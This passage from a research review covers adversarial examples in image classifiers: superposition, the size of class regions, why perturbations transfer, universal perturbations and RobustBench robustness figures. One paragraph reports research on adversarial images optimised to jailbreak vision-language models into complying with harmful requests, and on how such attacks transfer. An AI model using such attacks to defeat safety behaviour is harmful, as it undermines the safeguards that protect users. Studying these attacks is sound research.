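Stevinson and colleagues then varied the number of classes while holding the number of dimensions fixed. With a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was:

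| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

An independent replication found the same pattern with somewhat different numbers. Over the same range, robust accuracy fell from 100% to 19% with two dimensions and from 97% to 30% with five. In this task, overlap between classes is enough to cause adversarial examples.

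A second result is less informative than it looks. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising class k above class j is proportional to

$$W_e^{\mathsf T}(w_k-w_j),$$

where W_e is the compressing layer and w_k and w_j are the class directions. Perturbations found by PGD had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random directions. But in a linear network the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients whether or not classes overlap. In the replication, attacks also matched the predicted direction in networks with a separate dimension for every class, where they failed to change the answer.

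### Cause or companion in image classifiers

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores. They measured how each attack changed the scores of the classes that were neither the original nor the new answer. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". They then compared these side effects with the ones that the overlaps between class directions predict. On CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, the results were:

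| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with predicted side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the bottleneck is narrow, the overlaps predict the side effects well. The last column bears most directly on whether overlap causes vulnerability to attack. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed four fifths of the overlap, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack fell from 20% to 15%.

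Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity, because accuracy on clean, blurred and noisy images rose as the bottleneck widened, but accuracy under attack didn't. The figures also show that overlap between the class directions was not the main reason these classifiers were fragile. Overlap between features in earlier layers may still be harmful, but the experiment didn't manipulate those layers.

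They also trained networks without a bottleneck, using increasingly strong weight decay. The number of dimensions the activations effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This result also concerns which classes an attack disturbs, not how often it succeeds.

Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples. The logistic regression that misclassified 99% of perturbed 3s and 7s in 2014 uses a single direction among 784 pixels, so it has more than enough dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and they suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. In their view, near-linearity lets gradient attacks work, and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. The evidence so far shows that superposition accompanies fragility in large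 networks and shapes some attacks, but not how much of the fragility would remain without it.

### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues start from the whole image space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. Most such images are nothing like photographs, so a dataset can't supply them. The researchers generated them in four steps:

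1. Draw every pixel at random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a step up the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen class.
3. Clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes 0.9.

This amounts to a targeted attack on noise with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Repeating it up to a million times gives a cloud of points for each class, whose dimension they estimated in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the cloud along its perpendicular principal directions:

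$$d_{PR}=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The other estimate compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the volume around a point grows as the dth power of the radius, so when d is large the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. The logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/d, which means a gap of about 5% in 20 dimensions. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and with too few the estimate is too low. Salvatore and colleagues therefore report its results for networks as lower bounds.

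For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, with a lower probability threshold of 0.8, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

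They found the same in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its regions had a ratio of over 135,000, and the region for a caption of random letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the researchers call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment". The noise inputs that Goodfellow and colleagues saw networks classify confidently in 2014 would be typical members of these oversized class regions.

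### From dimension to distance

If a class fills nearly all of the image space, any image should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for an idealised region, a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. They placed its centre at random in the unit cube and calculated the distance from the ellipsoid to another random point.

Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so the difference between the point and the centre has variance 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, and each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R counts. Together,

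$$\mathbb E[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2 .$$

In the simulation with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance was about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The expected squared distance between two random points is 512.

Because of the second term, the distance depends on size as well as dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 468. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii that gave the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the estimated volume of a real network's region. Even then, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, about four times the longest perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ellipsoid shows how high dimension could bring a class closer, but it doesn't show that the class is close enough for an attacker to reach.

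### Eighteen networks

The account predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional class regions that lie further from random points. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking and found both trends. The average squared distance from noise was about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero as dimension rose. Distances from real images of other classes were slightly shorter and varied in much the same way across networks. The ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

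Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Only their lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that people could recognise. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, these classes were horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network fits the trend less well. It has 43% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all its samples looked like noise. A network can therefore become much more robust while some of its class regions stay almost as high-dimensional as a standard network's.

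None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional regions, so the trend is a correlation. Adversarial training also shrinks the input gradient, which could by itself make a network more robust and move its confident regions away from noise. A direct test would reduce the dimension of the regions without adversarial training and then measure robustness.

The threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of at least 0.95, while robust ones give 0.6 to 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes many ordinary photographs for a standard network but only unusually clear examples for a robust one. This could make a robust network's regions look smaller and more distant than they would at a threshold matched to its usual confidence.

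### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, every network's class regions have the full 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is, by the same continuity argument that ruled out isolated adversarial examples. The two estimates instead describe how the sampled points are spread out.

That spread depends on where the sampling starts. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, and a million noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. The figures for the standard networks are almost identical. Gradient ascent seems to reach a confident classification so quickly that the samples are still essentially the starting noise. If so, the high dimension and the short distance from noise both reflect how little the samples have moved, and the first can't explain the second. In a robust network, the ascent has to move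 further and adds more of a shared class pattern, which lowers the participation ratio. Part of the correlation between dimension and distance is therefore built into the method.

Using gradients causes practical problems too. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with masked gradients because sampling them would have taken much more computation. On the more robust networks, the search sometimes needed added noise or momentum, and it never succeeded for two combinations of network and class. The distances it found are upper bounds, since a shorter path may exist. The neighbour estimates kept rising with the number of samples, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

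The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares all the images a network accepts as cats with only actual photographs of cats. A person would still see a cat if faint noise changed the photograph in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people accept as cats is also larger than the set of photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues consider the linear explanation incomplete because iterated attacks work better than single steps. Yet a linear classifier has oversized regions too. In the earlier example with 784 pixels and weights of ±0.05, the probability exceeds 0.9 whenever the score exceeds 2.2, which restricts one direction and leaves the other 783 free. From a score of zero, changing each pixel by 0.056 is enough to reach the region, because the small contributions add up. The 2014 linear explanation can thus account for why the region is so close, while the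 participation ratio measures how many directions remain free.

High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin's classifier of half-black and half-white images has no adversarial examples, even though its dimension and the closeness of noise images to its boundary would both suggest that it is easy to fool. It assigns half of a 10,000-dimensional space to each class, and noise images lie almost exactly on the boundary because their right halves average mid-grey.

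## Why one perturbation fools many networks

A perturbation made for one network often fools another, even if the second network has a different design or was trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this transfer in 2013, and it is a useful test of any explanation for adversarial examples. If networks were fragile only because of accidents in their own weights, an attacker would need a new perturbation for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that when several networks misclassify the same adversarial example, they often choose the same wrong class, which is even harder to explain.

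### A common linear classifier

According to the linear explanation, a perturbation works if it has a positive dot product with the input gradient and is large enough. Many directions meet the first condition, so adversarial examples fill broad regions, and a point in one network's region has a good chance of being in another's. To explain why the networks also give the same wrong answer, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all networks trained on a task resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data because the patterns it learns generalise.

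To test this, they made adversarial MNIST digits for a maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to two shallow models:

| Shallow model | Chose the maxout network's wrong class | Same, counting only digits that both models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The hypothesis predicts the softmax classifier's high agreement. Dividing the first column by the second also gives each shallow model's error rate on these digits, about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. FGSM examples made for the softmax classifier itself fooled it 99.9% of the time at ε = 0.25. If ε was the same here, the perturbations made for the maxout network fooled the softmax classifier much less often, so the two models' sensitive directions can't have been very close.

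The agreement figures also lack a baseline. Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but some digits look alike, and any two reasonable classifiers might mistake a 4 for a 9. The RBF network gave the same wrong answer as the softmax classifier on 53.6% of the examples both misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly linearly, but similar-looking digits could produce the same figure. Knowing how often the models agree on their ordinary mistakes would help to separate these explanations. The researchers claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and accepted that it doesn't explain every shared mistake.

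### Counting shared directions

If adversarial examples fill broad regions, many different directions should fool a network, and researchers can test how many of them also fool a second one. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues did this with perpendicular directions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017).

Suppose the loss is linear and a step of length 1 along the gradient is just enough to change the answer. An attacker who can take a step of length 5 can change the answer along any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2. The squared cosines between a vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/0.2², or 25, perpendicular directions can each change the answer. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this maximum can be reached and showed how to construct the directions. In general, if the required cosine is α, the maximum is 1/α²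 rounded down, or the number of pixels if that is smaller.

They built such a set for each MNIST digit and counted the directions that really fooled the source network and those that also fooled a target network. They then tried random perturbations from the space that the successful directions span. All the perturbations had an ℓ2 length of up to 5, a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 per pixel:

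| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random perturbations that fool the source | Random perturbations that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared a space of about 25 dimensions, but by the formula, halving the permitted length of the perturbation would leave only a quarter as many. The convolutional networks, which are closer in design to the ones used for photographs, shared only about two dimensions.

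*PubDef* (2023) also looked for a shared subspace, by collecting 264 transfer attacks on the same CIFAR-10 image and checking whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation among them. It found some evidence of this for attacks made on robustly trained networks, but examined only three images.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries by moving each digit along a line and recording where each model changed its answer. In the adversarial direction, the source network changed its answer after an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the source network's. A perturbation of length 5 goes past both boundaries. When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop the attack.

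How far a perturbation goes past the source network's decision boundary seems to matter a great deal for transfer. One attack searched only the region around each digit where the network is linear. It fooled the source on 93% of digits, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for an ordinary gradient step. Perturbations confined to that region probably can't go far past the source's boundary. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together along random directions and along lines towards digits of other classes, so models that learn the same task resemble each other in general, not only in the directions where they are easily fooled.

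### Perturbations made without a network

The hypothesis of a common linear classifier can be tested more directly by computing a perturbation from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then moved every test digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. Tanay and Griffin's nearest-centroid classifier is most sensitive to changes in this direction.

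| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

People can still easily recognize the correct digit, although some images contain a faint trace of the other one. Since the perturbation didn't come from any model, its success can't depend on quirks that the models happen to share. Tramèr and colleagues proved that it must work on some inputs if two conditions hold: the model's final weights align closely enough with the difference between the classes' average features, and the model's feature layers roughly preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network didn't meet the second condition and was also the hardest to fool.

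They then built a task in which transfer fails. Gradient attacks ordinarily transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier of 3s and 7s more than 60% of the time. To prevent this, they gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. If both versions of each pattern are equally common, each pixel averages zero in both classes, so a linear model can't use it. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit.

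Both models remained fragile, but to different attacks. Reversing the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic model, while the usual gradient attack fooled only the linear one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. So two accurate but fragile models that take the same pixels as input share adversarial examples only if they also rely on the same patterns.

### One pattern for most images

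Transfer usually means that one altered image fools several networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that fool a network on most images. Their method goes through a set of training images with a running perturbation v:

1. Add v to the next image and check whether the network's answer changes.
2. If it doesn't, find the shortest extra perturbation that changes it, and add that to v.
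3. Shrink v back to the permitted size if necessary.
4. Keep going through the images until v fools a large enough share of them.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet images to compute a single perturbation for each of six networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The perturbations changed the networks' answers on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the answer on more than 30% of new images.

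The perturbations also transferred between networks, with one made for a given network changing another's predictions on 39% to 74% of images. Rates were highest between networks of similar design, at about 73% for VGG-16 and VGG-19. Fine-tuning a network on a pool of universal perturbations computed for it helped only a little. A newly computed perturbation still changed 76% of its predictions, down from 94%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

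Universal perturbations are easy to understand in a linear classifier, where adding v to any image changes the score of class k by w_k·v. If v raises one class's score by more than the usual gap between the top classes, nearly every image gets that label. With only two classes, v can fool the classifier on images from at most one of them, because it moves the other class's images further from the decision boundary. The deep networks behaved somewhat like this. With GoogLeNet, images from most classes ended up with one of a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest occupy large regions of the image space.

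In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, so a universal perturbation can be short only if the damaging directions are related. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this on a network called CaffeNet by computing the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. At its end, such a perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so the collection records how the boundary is oriented near different images. A small number of directions accounted for much of the collection. They then compared perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image:

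| Perturbation | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole image space | 10% |
| Random direction among the 100 main boundary directions | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

If the boundary's orientations near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about ten times as long. Processing the images in a different order produced a different universal perturbation for GoogLeNet each time, and the cosine between any two of five such perturbations was at most 0.1. The images therefore share a space of damaging directions rather than a single one, much as different networks shared such a space in Tramèr and colleagues' work on digits.

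A perturbation that fools one network on many images may not fool other networks. In the random two-layer ReLU networks of Bubeck and colleagues, the universal direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. The gradient at any input is the same sum taken over only the half of the units that are on, so its cosine with the universal direction is about 0.7. A second network with different random weights has a different universal direction, and with 784 inputs the cosine between the two directions is typically about 0.04. Random weights can explain universal perturbations within one network, but two networks will share them only if training makes the networks alike.

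### Shared features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that different networks learn many of the same non-robust features during training, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features will mislead every network that learned it.

They tested this with the relabelled images from their next-class experiment, in which a ResNet-50's adversarial perturbations were the only clue to the new labels. They trained networks of five different architectures on these images and measured their accuracy on ordinary test photographs. An architecture that did well must be good at learning the patterns that the ResNet-50 used. Separately, they trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often.

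Five architectures is a small sample, and one similar to ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to brittle features. Still, Nakkiran's perturbations fit the pattern, since they almost never transferred and new networks learned nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* uses shared features to design targeted adversarial examples that transfer well, drawing on the link between robust and non-robust features.

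### Shared overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to similar patterns of overlap between features. If two networks pack their classes into a small space in the same arrangement, raising the evidence for one class has the same side effects in both.

They tested this in their artificial task by training networks with seven classes in two dimensions from different random starts. They varied only how the pieces of evidence occurred together in the training inputs, and measured transfer between 45 pairs of networks in each condition:

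| Correlations in the inputs | Effect on the arrangement of class directions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies freely between networks | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | Paired classes become perpendicular | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring occur together | Nearly the same in every network, apart from rotation | 98% |

Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves the best attack on its inputs unchanged. In these linear networks, the class scores depend only on dot products between those directions, which a rotation preserves. The rotated network therefore gives the same scores as the original for every input, so any explanation would predict that attacks transfer perfectly between the two.

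The 5% figure is more informative because networks in this task reached over 95% accuracy. A pair could therefore agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still share almost no attacks. Each network had its own side effects when the data didn't determine the arrangement.

Vision transformers trained from different random starts had similar overlaps between class directions, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. This similarity could help attacks transfer, but it isn't independent evidence for the account. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had closer directions, and networks that had learned the same visual features would also have similar overlaps.

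### Vision and vision-language models

The same perturbation can fool two networks even if their activations are not similar. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider a network that computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of H internal activations. A second network rotates these activations and adjusts w to compensate. The two networks give the same answer for every image, so any perturbation of the pixels transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds the best perturbation for the first network's activations directly to those of the second, the effect is multiplied by the cosine of a random angle. This cosine is negative half the time, which reverses the effect, and its typical size is 1/√H, or about 4% when H is 512.

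To test whether trained networks behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialisation. They optimised single perturbations to get 20 images of one class classified as another. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the optimisation. Activation perturbations worked on the networks they were optimised against but rarely on others, with occasional exceptions at the first layer.

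The experiment's ℓ∞ budgets for pixels ranged from 0.25 to 1. If the pixels were on the usual 0-to-1 scale, the smallest budget was about eight times the common 8/255, so the perturbations could have contained visible parts of the target class. The experiment shows that networks can respond similarly to pixels while organising their activations differently, but it is weaker evidence about imperceptible perturbations.

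The same distinction may explain mixed results for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Gupta and colleagues optimised images to make such models comply with harmful requests, and found that these jailbreaks transferred only between models whose internal representations were closely aligned. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports much broader transfer for attacks on CLIP encoders, which process images for many of these models. A single perturbation worked across CLIP encoders, datasets and tasks, and transferred better when more encoders were used to design it. Gupta and colleagues saw no such benefit from attacking up to seven ResNet18s at once, perhaps because networks with the same design and training data add little variety. The attacks also differ in that misleading an encoder about a picture only requires patterns that encoders share, whereas a jailbreak has to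 steer a particular language model through the encoder's output.

### Telling the accounts apart

Overfitting can't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images, since each network would overfit to different images. Vardi and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case either. They build their perturbation from the training points, so it should transfer between networks trained on the same data, but separate sets of nearly perpendicular points would give nearly unrelated perturbations.

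The linear and feature accounts differ on the task with two signed pixels. Two quadratic models would presumably both learn the product of the pixels and share the resulting weakness, although no linear classifier trained on the same data would have it. The feature account predicts this because it applies whether or not the shared pattern is linear. On ordinary images the two accounts are more alike than they seem, since Goodfellow and colleagues also held that networks learn similar weights because those weights generalise.

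The relabelling experiment helps to separate shared features from shared overlaps. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a truck as a car mainly through side effects, by raising the evidence for ships and lowering it for horses. A new network trained on such images would learn to associate those changes with cars, which wouldn't help it recognise real cars. Ilyas and colleagues' new networks recognised real objects well above chance, so at least some perturbations contain patterns of the target class. To measure how much of the transfer comes from overlaps instead, researchers could sort perturbations by how strongly they affect unrelated classes, then compare how often each group transfers and how much a new network learns from it.

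## How robust the best models are now

Ordinary training still gives image classifiers no measurable robustness at the usual budgets. RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues maintain, includes undefended networks for comparison:

| Test | Undefended network, clean images | Undefended network, under attack | Best defended network, clean images | Best defended network, under attack |
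|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | not listed | not listed | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The newest entries date from 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented the CIFAR-10 network most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked that network first in June 2026. The best ImageNet network misclassifies two fifths of the images at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. It is more accurate than the undefended network on clean images because it is a much larger and newer design.

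Small differences in the ranking mean little. The top two ImageNet networks are 0.12 percentage points apart, or six of the 5,000 test images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% for the second network on a random sample of 1,000 images, compared with 59.56% in the ranking.

### Four attacks on every image

The figures come mainly from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, so a tester can't weaken them with bad settings. One raises the usual loss. The other raises a loss based on the raw class scores z, which in its basic form is

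$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing by their difference protects the attack from a simple kind of gradient masking. Suppose the scores are 10, 4 and 2, and the first class is correct. If someone multiplies the last layer's weights by 100, the network gives the same answers, but the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. The loss above is −0.75 in both cases and still has a usable gradient.

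Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary rather than the point of highest loss. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the ones that help the attack, so it works even when the gradients are useless.

Croce and colleagues show the benefit of combining attacks by testing a 2019 network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of them correctly before any attack and 29 under a standard PGD attack. The first of AutoAttack's PGD versions left 27 correct, and the second fooled the network on one more.

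The RobustBench leaderboards accept a defence only if its input gradients are generally non-zero, it gives the same output every time, and it doesn't run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* studied defences that adjust the image or the network during classification and found that none was significantly better than an ordinary robust network.

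### Estimates that later fell

Every figure in the ranking is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed where the earlier ones failed.

*MeanSparse* (2024) shows how this can change a ranking. It adds an operation before the activation functions of a trained network that replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself. The method seemed to set new records on several datasets. The CIFAR-10 figure in the third column below comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 robust models, and the others from the original paper:

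| Test | Network without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, in the RobustBench tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In every row, the apparent gain has become a small loss. Croce and colleagues list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, so stronger attacks probably explain the change, though they don't give the reason in their tables. The operation is flat around the average, which could have kept AutoAttack from finding useful gradients.

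An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence, for example by replacing a step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation. Such attacks have broken many published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at a single conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported breaking thirteen more, although the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks.

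AutoAttack found many of the same failures without being tailored to each defence. According to Croce and colleagues, it lowered almost every robust accuracy it was used to recheck. An early copy of the ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, has entries up to late 2020. Four of the published defences on it had between 0.00% and 1.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and two had appeared at leading conferences.

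Some new defences are still being broken. In 2024 Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of a new ensemble defence on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. PGD training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and the early ranking lists it at 44.04%.

### One budget or the whole curve

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a good attack gives an incomplete result if it tests only one budget. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer on each image, so one set of runs gives the robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if five correctly classified images need changes of 2, 5, 7, 12 and 20 steps out of 255, accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 20% at 16.

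For each image, Scionis and colleagues took the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a large pool, then looked for a small group of attacks that gets close to this result with limited computation. They tested their groups on 13 defended models not used to choose the attacks, and measured success across the whole range of budgets. The groups did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞ and, with only 4,000 network evaluations, on 12 of 13 under ℓ2. AutoAttack therefore doesn't always find the smallest perturbation that current methods can, and the pool itself could miss smaller ones.

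The models' ranking also depended on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞, and 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2.

### The cost on clean images

Bunzel compared robust models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On clean images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture.

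Bunzel also compares robust models with the best ordinary classifier of any design, which makes the average accuracy gap 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet. These larger figures combine the accuracy lost to robustness with the effects of different architectures and training data. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network is only about one point less accurate than the undefended network in the ranking, but reaching that accuracy took a much larger network and hundreds of millions of artificial training images.

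### What scale buys

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 60% in 2019, 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Many of the gains came from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure how much these can improve robust accuracy.

They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted curves to the loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, one of their formulas is

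$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they are. Worse images raise both E and the amount of data needed.

The fits suggest increasing the number of weights (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. The previous record network had too many weights for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. Their largest network, trained on 500 million samples, reached the current record of 73.71%.

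The formula predicts small returns from using more computation than the record network did. With 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times as many as that network used, the predicted loss is 0.53, of which 0.48 can't be removed. The estimates are that accuracy would level off near 90% and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

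Two of their formulas gave similar values for the irreducible loss, 0.48 and 0.52. But all the networks were WideResNets trained in much the same way, and the predicted curve extends many orders of magnitude beyond the data. The prediction is for what this method would achieve with more resources, and a better method could follow a different curve.

### When the attack changes the picture

The predicted ceiling led Bartoldson and colleagues to look at the test images. Their best network got 2,629 of the 10,000 images wrong under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it also got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people also labelled the clean versions. The three people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions.

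An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of that class. By the usual definition, these images are not adversarial examples. At 32 × 32 pixels, a budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough for an attack on a robust network to change what people see.

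Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling formula. The network's accuracy is 73.71%, and removing the invalid images raises the two figures to 96.46% for people and 79.49% for the network. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people, though they may explain why nobody can reach 100% on this test. The figures are rough because there were only three human labellers, all from the research team.

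### What a certificate guarantees

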